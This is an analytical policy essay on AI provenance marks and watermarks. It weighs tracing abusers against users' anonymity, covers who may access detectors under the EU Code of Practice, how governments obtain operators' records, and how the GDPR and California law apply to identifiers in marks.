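For some victims, such as the California students in the fake nude pictures, nothing helps much until someone finds the culprit. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) says that a child's classmates often make such images. It has also seen offenders create an explicit picture of a child who refused to send one, then use it to blackmail the child for more. An "AI-generated" label would do little for that child. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) concluded in *In Transparency We Trust?*, a Mozilla Foundation report,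 that visible labels and audible warnings may not prevent harm or deal with it afterwards, especially in sensitive cases.

Identifying one uploader can help many victims. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) describes some of the first arrests under the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old of posting 113 albums of AI-generated images and videos of about 50 women, including actresses, politicians and former classmates. The albums drew nearly a million views. A website can delete albums, but an anonymous uploader can replace them. Victims of fraud and impersonation also need to know who is responsible, since they can't sue or prosecute someone they can't name.

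Fear of getting caught might also deter some people. A teenager who knows that every picture leads back to his account has more reason to hesitate than one who thinks he can't be traced. But this works only on people who know about the mark. Printer dots can't have deterred many forgers while most owners of colour printers had never heard of them.

### What tracing has achieved so far

Account records have led police to suspects in several recent cases. In May 2026 xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, reported a user to NCMEC, and that July Florida deputies arrested a 25-year-old man, according to Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026). Denver7's *Boulder man arrested for AI-generated nude images of children* describes a similar case in which PicsArt, an AI photo editor, flagged an account and its images. NewsChannel 5's *Recent Nashville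 arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* describes a case in which the messaging service Discord reported an account and its internet address. Nashville police made an arrest nearly eight months after receiving the tip.

Sometimes the police already have a suspect and want proof. While investigating a man for a campaign of threats and false reports, the FBI obtained a warrant for his conversations with Grok. It received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos resembling a woman he exercised with, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*.

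An operator can also work backwards from a prompt to an unknown user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first publicly known federal warrant to have OpenAI identify someone, in this case the administrator of several child abuse sites. He had discussed his ChatGPT use with an undercover agent, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, and the prompts seemed unrelated to his alleged crimes. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this kind of request a reverse search. The government has since arrested a suspect, but the arrest alone doesn't show that OpenAI's records identified him.

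In all these accounts, people were traced through company reports, account records and prompts, not through a mark in a picture. The accounts are good evidence that operators can help find people, but weak evidence for adding marks. A list of arrests also can't show whether marks deter abuse. To show that, someone would have to compare a service before and after it introduced marks, or compare it with a similar service that had none.

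A mark would help most when a picture isn't linked to an account. If boys pass a fake nude around a school by phone, the police may not know which of dozens of AI apps produced it, or therefore which company to ask. With a mark that identified the app, they would know, and with a request identifier they could also find the right log entry. xAI and PicsArt didn't need a mark because the images were on their own systems.

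### What users lose

EFF objected to printer dots partly because they could expose people with good reason to stay anonymous. In 2005 its attorney Lee Tien compared these people to the Soviet dissidents who made *samizdat*, copies of banned writing passed from hand to hand. He argued in EFF's announcement that underground movements will always need anonymous paper and that the dots make it "easier for governments to find dissenters". EFF also worried about people who print something about a private medical condition. Its main objection was that the government could identify any of these people without a court order and without telling them.

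In *Printers and Privacy*, Ramasastry (2005) added the example of a foreign student in the United States who protests anonymously against his own government. If American officials shared what they knew about his printer, his government could punish him when he went home. She also asked whether private litigants might use the dots as evidence. If a woman left a violent husband and wrote about him anonymously, he could try to use a custody case to find out whether she was the author.

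Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports on Justice Department subpoenas to identify people who had criticised ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. A lawyer for one of them said that some of her client's posts were as simple as an expletive followed by "ICE". The subpoena didn't specify a post, but she suspected that the government cared about one that seemed to mention an officer who had shot a protester, and where he had lived. The government may have had a safety concern, but she couldn't tell, and the department declined to comment. If AI marks identified users, investigators could also seek critics' identities from an operator's log.

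Access Now draws the firmest conclusion, that nobody should have to reveal personal information to third parties to use generative AI. It also opposes any legal or default duty on users to mark their output. Users should choose whether to include a mark, and whether that mark identifies the model or themselves. This would protect a dissident, but a blackmailer would choose no mark. Access Now's position therefore means giving up on marks as a way to catch people who want to stay hidden, and its paper recommends helping readers verify trusted sources instead.

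The loss of privacy would also be uneven among innocent users, because a translation by Claude carries a much stronger watermark than a light correction, according to Anthropic. If the mark identified accounts, a care worker who has Claude translate her letter from Portuguese would be easier to trace than a colleague who asks it to fix his commas, because English is not her first language. The same would apply to someone who asks an AI to turn rough notes into prose because a disability makes writing difficult. Even a mark that names only the model can affect privacy. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) warns that detectors could expose the use of AI in sensitive or anonymised writing.

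Traceability can harm people who may not have used AI at all, because a false match or a forged mark can lead to their accounts. The accused person then has to show that she didn't make something, and the best evidence is a log that belongs to the operator. Police have made this kind of mistake with face recognition. The AI Incident Database lists reports of wrongful arrests of Black men in New Jersey in 2019 and Detroit in 2020. Face recognition and watermark detection fail in different ways, but an officer can treat a match from either as proof when it is only a lead.

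### Anonymous speech in American law

The leading American case on anonymous leaflets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to include the name and address of whoever was responsible for it. After the tax finally passed, a school official who had supported it filed a complaint, and the state fined McIntyre $100. She died before the case ended, but her executor continued it and won 7–2.

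The Court held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The protection applies whether she fears retaliation or ostracism or just wants privacy. A law that burdens core political speech must be narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest. Ohio said its law informed voters, but the Court replied that readers learn very little from the name of a private citizen they don't know. Ohio also wanted to prevent fraud and libel. The Court took this more seriously, but the state already banned false campaign statements directly, and the naming rule covered truthful leaflets as well.

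Scalia (1995), in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, dissented, pointing out that every state except California had some version of the rule.

The decision has limits that matter for AI marks. The Court accepted that people can abuse anonymity to commit fraud, and that a state might justify a narrower identification rule. It also distinguished *Buckley v. Valeo*, where it had approved a duty to report campaign spending to a federal commission. Such a report reveals much less than a name on a leaflet, which ties a person to her exact opinions. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't directly stop a company from choosing to mark its users' outputs.

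A law that put every user's name on AI-written political leaflets would look much like Ohio's. A law requiring a hidden number and a log would also tie a person to her exact words, but readers wouldn't see her name, and an official would need the log to find it. *McIntyre* doesn't settle how a court should treat such a law.

### Do people go quiet when others can identify them?

Researchers cannot easily count the leaflets that people decide not to write, so they look for a sudden change in behaviour after people learn that someone can watch or identify them.

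Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of the NSA's online surveillance. The articles covered subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", which he took from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095, or about 19%.

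An average can hide a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. Views dropped immediately by 995,085, about a third of the May total, and then began to rise again. But the article on Hamas had drawn huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and monthly views, which had been rising by 41,421 a month, began falling by 26,092 a month.

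The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence for a lasting drop depends on leaving out one article. Penney had no true control group because the news could have affected every reader. For comparison, he used other security-related articles and Wikipedia's most popular pages. An earlier study of internet searches found a dip that lasted only a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid his topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

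Penney studied what people read under surveillance. Yang and Xu's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) is closer to provenance marking because it covers labels on what people write. On 28 April 2022, the Chinese social network Weibo began to show each user's province, or country if abroad, beside every post and comment. Yang and Xu were already saving the top comments on 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes, so they captured many before censors removed them.

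Officials had presented the labels as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference, but overseas users' comments on international news rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post before returning to normal. Comments by users in China on posts about a particular province fell 95%, from 8.21 to 0.42 per post. People from other provinces accounted for most of the decline, and much of the criticism disappeared along with their comments.

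Yang and Xu doubt that fear of the state was the main cause. Such fear should have made people most careful about their own province, where officials could most easily punish them, yet those commenters soon came back. The researchers blame other users, who began to answer outsiders with regional insults. Their data cover only the first days after the change, on prominent official accounts, but the result suggests that a label can silence people even if no official acts on it. This concern applies more to names that every reader can see than to numbers that only an operator can read, because strangers can't insult someone over a mark they can't see.

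There is much less evidence about AI marks. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found four customers who said they had cancelled, while Anthropic reported no overall increase in cancellations. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a paradox in which accurate watermarks make users worry about privacy, so they paraphrase their text and destroy the signal. Claude's mark doesn't identify anyone, so a mark that did might provoke a stronger reaction. But people who cancel or paraphrase are still writing, and neither source shows that anyone has kept quiet because of a mark.

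### Do marks mostly catch the innocent?

Opponents of user-level marks often argue that determined abusers will avoid or remove them, leaving only innocent people exposed. According to RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), rotating a picture slightly or converting it to another format can make its mark unreadable. A complete rewrite removes Claude's text watermark, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an image model that adds no mark. The Supreme Court had a similar doubt about Ohio's leaflet law, since a person willing to spread lies could also give a false name.

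The argument is convincing for professional fraudsters and state propaganda teams, who have the time and skill to avoid being traced. If they are the main target, a system of user-level marks would mostly collect information about people who saw no reason to hide.

This argument is much less convincing for impulsive offenders. The suspects reported by xAI and PicsArt had allegedly used commercial services through accounts that those companies could report. A 14-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably hasn't thought about removing watermarks. Even people who choose better tools can be careless later. Cole reports in Court Watch on a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of abusive images with Stable Diffusion, which people can run without an online account. He then allegedly sent some of them to a minor, and the FBI arrested him.

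Arrest reports can't show what share of abusers are careless, because careful ones are less likely to appear in them. Marking also doesn't help catch every careless abuser, since police may find some of them anyway. Suppose 1,000 people use a service to make abusive pictures, and 600 of them leave the mark intact. If the company's own checks and police work already identify 450 of those 600, the mark can help identify at most 150 more. To identify those 150, the service has to mark every user's pictures. The gain would be larger at a company that rarely checks what its users make, and larger still if most of the abusers were schoolchildren.

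### One complaint under four kinds of mark

The employee who drew the cartoon now believes that her managers have falsified safety records. At home, she uses her own account to ask an AI assistant to turn her notes into a complaint. She saves the complaint as a file and sends it to the company's directors from an anonymous address. Her managers want to know who wrote it.

| Mark in the complaint | Who could identify her | What they would need |
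|---|---|---|
| Shared "AI-made" mark | Nobody from the mark alone; the operator, if it stores chats | A copy of the complaint and a search of the stored chats |
| Request identifier | The operator, or someone who obtains its records | A way to read the number, and a log linking it to her account |
| Account number | The operator, or anyone who can read the number and has another text she is known to have written with that account | A way to read the number, and either the account list or the other text |
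| Signed name in a content credential | Anyone who receives the file | Free software that opens the credential |

To trace her with a request identifier, her managers would have to persuade the operator to search its log, or sue and ask a court to order the search. The police have a more direct route. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, notes that the affidavit for the ChatGPT warrant cited the Stored Communications Act, which covers the contents of messages and records about customers. The Act generally requires a warrant for contents but allows a subpoena for basic account details, so the police might learn her name more easily than they could read her chat. How far the Act applies to AI services is unsettled.

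An account number is riskier, because a signed memo she wrote with the same assistant could carry the same number and identify her without the operator's help. Her name in a signed credential is the riskiest, but also the easiest to leave behind. If she pastes the text into an email instead of attaching the file, the credential stays on her computer, while a number hidden in the wording is copied with the text.

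The marks work the same way when the complaint is malicious. According to the FBI, the man in the Grok case also sent anonymous reports to another man's employer, falsely calling him a child abuser and a drug addict. The victim of such a report has as strong a reason to find out who wrote it as the employee has to stay anonymous.

Her choice of account may matter more than the mark. If she had used her company's subscription, her managers might have been able to read the chat. The complaint's contents could also identify her. If only she and two others had seen the safety records, and those two never use AI, even the shared mark would point to her.

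## Should marks be readable by everyone, by vetted bodies or by the operator alone?

The managers looking for the author of the complaint could first test it for an AI mark if they had a detector. An operator can offer its detector to everyone, restrict it to approved bodies such as newsrooms and police forces, or keep it for its own use.

| | Everyone | Vetted bodies | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
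| What readers gain | They can check an output themselves | They can ask an approved body to check | Only what the operator chooses to tell them |
| What users risk | Employers, rivals and strangers can test whatever they write | Approved bodies can test it, including some with power over them | The operator can test it, and a court can order it to |
| How errors come to light | Anyone can try the detector on text they know a person wrote | Approved researchers can do so | The operator has to find and admit them |
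| How the secret could leak or be misused | People can test their edits until the mark disappears | Someone can borrow, steal or misuse an approved account | An employee or intruder can copy the key |

Reading a content credential requires no secret. But OpenAI's text detector needs the same key the model used to write the text, so anyone who obtained that key could also forge the mark.

An operator can protect the key by running the detector on its own server, but readers then have to send the operator the documents they want to check. Downloadable software would let readers keep their documents private, but it would put the key on their computers, where a skilled person might extract it.

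### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The AI Act requires providers to make AI content detectable whether or not they sign the Code.

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's Code bases access to a detector on who is likely to see the system's output. If the general public may see the output, they must be able to use the detector. A company whose system serves only a closed professional setting may limit the detector to people in that setting, provided it can stop the output from spreading further.

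The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, meaning text that isn't in a file that can hold metadata. Because these watermarks are less reliable, a company may limit access to the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. Under the Code, these experts include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

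Detectors must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use an expensive detector very heavily. Even these companies may not charge the regulators, police, journalists and researchers who are entitled to unlimited checks under the Code.

The Code also protects people who submit documents. A company must delete the content immediately after the test and may not use it for anything else, apart from a few purposes such as preventing abuse. For security, it may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time. The Code encourages companies to accept a processed version of a document that doesn't reveal its meaning, which would let readers use a server without disclosing what they are reading.

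Measure 2.3 requires the result to be easy to understand and, where possible, to show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Under Measure 2.1, the person who ran the test can download a signed copy of the result with a hash of the content, the time and the name of the detector.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give access

Anthropic uses the exception for text. Anyone can use its checker for files, but its watermark detector is in private preview, and the kinds of organisation on the Code's list have to apply for access. Anthropic also admits selected businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs to comply with the law. Since the watermark doesn't identify customers, the detector can't distinguish a company's own output from a letter that an employee wrote with Claude at home. Only the terms of access could stop an employer from testing the letter.

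OpenAI opened a public checker for images in May 2026 and added audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The checker now also accepts PDFs. For text, OpenAI considers applications from "research, academic, and similar institutions" that study the technology, and excludes other uses for now. A newspaper that wants to test a suspicious article doesn't appear to qualify, although the Code lists the media among the experts. Developers who turn on the watermark in their own apps don't automatically get access to the detector.

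Google at first limited full access to its SynthID Detector to vetted users, even for images. The *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate email address. These rules would have excluded a freelance reporter with a Gmail account, though the form directed other people to a simpler check in the Gemini app. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector is now open to everyone for images, video and audio, and also covers content from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA.

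Google's text watermark is much closer to being readable by the operator alone. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a company representative wrote that no public or self-service tool could check text from Google's hosted Gemini models. Users had asked what regulators could use, and the reply didn't mention a separate route for them. However, *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 announcement of its detection portal, listed text among the things people could upload.

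### Would restricting detectors prevent mistakes?

The main argument for restricting text detectors is that people will misunderstand their results. Suppose a lecturer tests 1,000 Romanian essays, 100 of which are unedited ChatGPT output. At the rates OpenAI measured before strengthening the signal, the detector would flag about 42 of those 100 and miss the other 58. It would also flag about nine of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves. If the lecturer accused every flagged student, about one accusation in six would be false.

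An expert would get the same results from the same essays, though she might choose a stricter threshold and would know that a negative result doesn't clear anyone. But the Code's list of experts includes universities, newspapers and police forces, which are among the most likely to accuse someone based on a test. The lecturer could qualify through her university, while a student she wrongly accused could not. Restricting access to experts reduces casual misuse, but it concentrates the remaining mistakes among institutions that can do serious harm with them.

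It does protect against people who test in bulk. If a manager could run 200 emails an employee wrote herself through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, he should expect about two false positives. If the tests were independent, he would have an 87% chance of getting at least one, which he could show her colleagues without mentioning the other 199 results.

### Would an open detector help people remove the mark?

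A student with access to a detector could change a few sentences of a ChatGPT essay, test it again and repeat until the detector no longer found a mark. If the detector gave a score, the student could also see which changes had helped.

In its response to the Code's second draft, Google argued that compulsory detectors would create a security risk by exposing how well marks perform and where people could attack them. It wanted the requirement removed or made voluntary. Failing that, it asked for detectors to return only "Detected" or "Not Detected", with no confidence score or signed report, and for permission to withdraw them.

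The drafters kept compulsory detectors and signed reports. But Measure 2.3 doesn't require confidence scores, and a company may retire a detector if it provides another that works at least as well and can still read old marks. Google signed the Code in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

Text marks are easy to remove, as MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported. A student can have another model paraphrase or translate his essay, and he would mainly use an open detector to check whether the mark was still detectable.

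The same trick works on pictures, yet Google and OpenAI have both opened their image detectors to the public, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable for images. OpenAI also limits the number of checks in its public service for developers, which slows repeated testing. The security argument therefore justifies limiting how people use a detector more clearly than it justifies keeping the public out.

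### What a closed detector hides

The argument for openness is that outsiders can't correct a company if only the company can read its marks. In the forum thread about Gemini, a developer of a small European game asked whether text from Gemini's API was watermarked, because EU law required him to mark it. A Google representative replied that it wasn't and that the company had no plans to change this, but later apologised and said the text was watermarked after all. Another developer asked when the watermarking had started, pointing out that "we have no means of checking the text itself".

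The confusion was about a basic fact on which the developers' legal duty depended. With a public detector, any developer could have generated a few long passages and tested them. Printer owners were in a similar position when supposedly only the Secret Service could read Xerox's dots.

A closed detector is most unfair to someone accused on the basis of its result. Suppose a newspaper uses one to tell a freelance writer that her article contains Claude's watermark, and she can't use the detector herself. If she had access, retesting the article would only give the same result, but she could test 30 articles she wrote in 2019, before the watermark existed. If two of those came back positive, the newspaper would have good reason to doubt its evidence.

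The signed report might help her a little, because its hash would show whether the newspaper tested her exact text or an altered copy. But the report goes to whoever ran the test, and neither measure requires the newspaper to share it with her.

Letting everyone read marks wouldn't protect against forgery. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, found that the text marks that best survive editing are also vulnerable to forgery. Marks that resist forgery, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Someone can add a hateful sentence to a watermarked article without destroying the mark, and a detector will still link the whole article to the AI company. If the detector were public, thousands of readers could check the altered article and wrongly conclude that the company's AI wrote all of it.

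Puccetti proposes a central verifier that could reduce dependence on each company. A trusted authority would run a public website where anyone could submit a text. The site would first look for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating company's detector, so readers would no longer need to guess which company to ask. However, a reader checking a confidential letter would be sharing it with all of these companies, unless the check used a version that hides the letter's meaning, as the Code suggests.

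The case for public access is strong for files, because reading a signature doesn't endanger the key. Current text detectors miss too much for a negative result to be useful to the public, and bulk testing could hurt innocent writers. To solve the freelance writer's problem, it would be enough to give anyone accused on the basis of a mark the signed report and let them have an independent researcher test other texts of their choice, without giving everyone unlimited use of the detector. The Code already gives researchers access, but it gives the accused no right to their help.

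### How governments obtain operators' records

When only the operator can link an output to an account, the employee's colleagues and most strangers can't identify her. A government can still order the operator to identify her.

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, October 2025) reported on the federal warrant issued in the search for the administrator of child abuse sites. As Pfefferkorn explains, investigators gave OpenAI the exact wording of his prompts and of ChatGPT's replies. They asked for names, addresses, payment data and other conversations linked to the account. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

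Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because such specific wording was very unlikely to lead to anyone else. She worries that a later warrant could ask for everyone who entered a certain prompt, including prompts about protests or abortion. Google faced a similar problem with warrants for every phone near a certain place. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that these grew to more than a quarter of all the American warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

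Companies' transparency reports show how often governments ask for user data. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, from its *Trust & transparency* for 2026, and from Anthropic. Account details include names, email addresses and payment information, while content means what users typed or uploaded and what the AI produced.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
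|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for account details. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data for both of its content requests and seven of the 20 others.

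The numbers are still small. OpenAI's disclosures in late 2025 covered at most 392 accounts, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). That is about one account for every two million users. But the table leaves out national security demands, which OpenAI may report only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for that period). The reports also don't show how many requests were like the warrant, which began with an output whose author the police didn't know.

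A mark could make tracing easier under OpenAI's rules for these requests. Under the policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI gives American authorities account details in response to a subpoena but requires a warrant for content. The request must contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. A request number hidden in an output might be enough by itself. An investigator could then quote the number in a subpoena and get a name, without asking anyone to search through chats.

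The company also promises in its policy to notify users before disclosure, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, which gives some users a chance to object. For European users, its Irish branch requires an order authorised by a judge. Other operators may be less strict. Pfefferkorn argues that American law requires a warrant for both prompts and replies, but notes that xAI's policy refers more loosely to a "subpoena, court order, or warrant".

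Operators also send information to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. According to OpenAI, these reports may contain information about the user, and NCMEC passes them to the police. Several reports can concern one person, so the total isn't a count of users, but it does show that in child abuse cases, the police get most of the information because the company looked for the material itself.

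Private litigants can obtain records too. In November 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to a company letter quoted by Willison (2025). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's conduct, not its users' conduct. An earlier order in the case had required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including those it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A court order can therefore override an operator's promise to delete its logs or the documents people submit to its detector. OpenAI promises not to store what people submit to its own checker, except where the law requires it.

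### Why access to a detector and access to a name need separate rules

Under the Code, police can use detectors for free to check whether a company's AI made something, but neither Measure 2.1 nor Measure 2.3 gives them the company's account records. An officer who gets a positive result knows which company to approach, and then needs a subpoena, a warrant or the equivalent in another country to learn who the user was.

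A completely public detector need not identify anyone. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the result for an image lists the company, the model and the time of generation, but not the user. Keeping a detector secret doesn't make users anonymous either, since the federal warrant would have worked the same way if ChatGPT's text had contained no mark and no detector had existed.

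Puccetti expects schools to adopt self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. A tutor could then see both whether AI had written an essay and what the student had asked for. That may be reasonable in an exam, where students know about the arrangement, but it would be much more intrusive if the logs included a student's private questions.

Measure 2.3 also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of access. If a watermark or metadata contains additional information, companies must include it in the detection result. The Code encourages companies to consider showing different levels of detail to different people, but its stated reason is to avoid confusing the public, not to protect the user. Read literally, the rule could require a public detector to display a creator's name from a file's metadata or a request number from a picture's watermark. European data protection law still applies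 and might prevent some of these disclosures.

Google proposed, for security reasons, showing only "Detected" or "Not Detected" as the result. This would also avoid the problem, but it would tell readers less about where a picture came from.

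## What do laws require or forbid a mark to say about a person?

A detector can only reveal what a company has put in the mark. The EU, California, China and India now require AI companies to mark at least some of their output. None requires the mark to name the user, but California, China and India each require some kind of identifier. Whether anyone can trace that identifier to a person depends largely on the operator's records.

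### The EU's AI Act and its Code

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in the European Commission's Code. The article doesn't require the mark to identify who made the output, so Anthropic can comply with a text watermark that contains no information about the user. In the blog post *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026), a professor of internet law, writes that the article's purpose is to alert people that text may be artificial, "not to say who wrote it".

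The duty began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. The duty doesn't apply when the AI only helps with standard editing. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Code covers the contents of a mark in more detail. A company that signs must do anything that signatories "will" do under the Code, but anything they are "encouraged" to or "may" do is voluntary.

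Under Sub-measure 1.1.1, which covers metadata, signatories will record whether AI generated or manipulated the file and sign that record. The Code encourages them to add further details, but without privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary or an end-user asks for it, signatories must follow data protection law. The Code also encourages them to store this information apart from the AI record, which should make it easier to show readers one without the other.

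This is weaker than a ban on identifying users. The advice to leave out privacy-sensitive information is part of a voluntary measure, and the only firm duty is to obey data protection law, which binds every company anyway. The sub-measure on watermarks sets no limits on the hidden message, so a signatory could put a request identifier in every picture, as Paint does, without breaching it.

Measure 1.3 of the Code recommends that metadata include the name of the AI system, the company that provides it and the time of generation. Companies may add the model and its version. For edited content, the Code encourages them to record the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. All of these details describe the system and what it did.

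Under sub-measure 1.1.3, signatories may log their outputs, or store *fingerprints* (compact descriptions that still match after small changes), to check whether their system made something. These records must be limited to output data, so they shouldn't include the account that made the request. Signatories must also give users control over the logging, show them the logging policy, delete logged outputs as soon as they have served their purpose, and respect the protection of journalists' sources.

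But an operator may also keep account records for billing or to investigate abuse. Those records would identify the employee who drew the cartoon, and the sub-measure doesn't appear to cover them.

### When a random number is personal data

The AI Act and the Code leave companies free to use request identifiers, so the limits come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Data subject, personal data, pseudonymous data and anonymous data* (Korff, 2025) explains that the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person may be identifiable through a number as well as a name. A court deciding whether someone is identifiable considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

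Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) draws on *Breyer* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to dynamic IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers temporarily assign to customers. German government websites stored visitors' addresses, but only the internet providers knew whose they were. The Court held that an address was personal data for a website's operator if the operator had a legal way to find out whose it was, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack.

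A 2025 case involved codes that are even closer to a request identifier. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the Board had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people.

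*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports three findings that bear on marks. First, a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. Second, coded data isn't always personal data for everyone, since the code may effectively stop a recipient from identifying anybody. Third, the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the Board, not Deloitte, could identify them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does.

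On the first finding, the employee's cartoon probably relates to her, because it expresses her opinion of her managers. Whether someone can identify her from the number is a harder question, and the answer differs for each person or company that has the number.

| Who has the number | What else they have | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with a log | The account that made the request | Yes |
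| Operator that has deleted the link | Perhaps prompts or times in other records | Only if those records could restore the link |
| Colleague who extracts the number | No access to the log | Probably not |
| Police investigating a crime | The power to demand the log | Probably, as long as the log exists |

Her managers are a borderline case. If they just dislike the cartoon, they have no obvious legal way to get the operator's log. If the cartoon defamed one of them and a court would order the operator to name her, *Breyer* suggests that the number could be personal data for them too.

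An account number is personal data for more of the people who can read it than a new number for each request would be. The July 2026 guidelines on anonymisation from the board of European privacy regulators (EDPB, 2026) treat a person as identifiable if someone can realistically distinguish her from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently. A forum moderator who could read account numbers could block everything from one account without learning its owner's name, but he couldn't do that if the number changed with each request.

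The GDPR lets an operator use personal data if it has a legal basis, collects only what it needs and deletes the data when it no longer needs it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act would be a poor legal basis for linking marks to accounts, because an operator can comply with it without doing so. The operator would more likely rely on its interest in preventing abuse, which it would have to weigh against its users' interests. National data protection authorities enforce these rules with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

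The EU's definition of personal data may change. In a reform package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed adding that information isn't personal for a given organisation "merely because another entity can identify that natural person" (quoted in Stalla-Bourdillon, *Deja vu in data protection*). In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Under either version, a request number would remain personal data for an operator that can look up the account. The Commission's change would matter more to companies that receive marked files from others.

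### California's required identifier

California has changed its AI Transparency Act twice since passing it in 2024. The original law, SB 942, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the Act. The governor signed SB 1000 and it took effect immediately, according to *California Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

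*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave legislators in June, describes the state's plan in three steps. California would label AI content "fake", label much real content "real" and display those labels prominently online. The plan does not include identifying users, but the Act requires a field that could help identify them.

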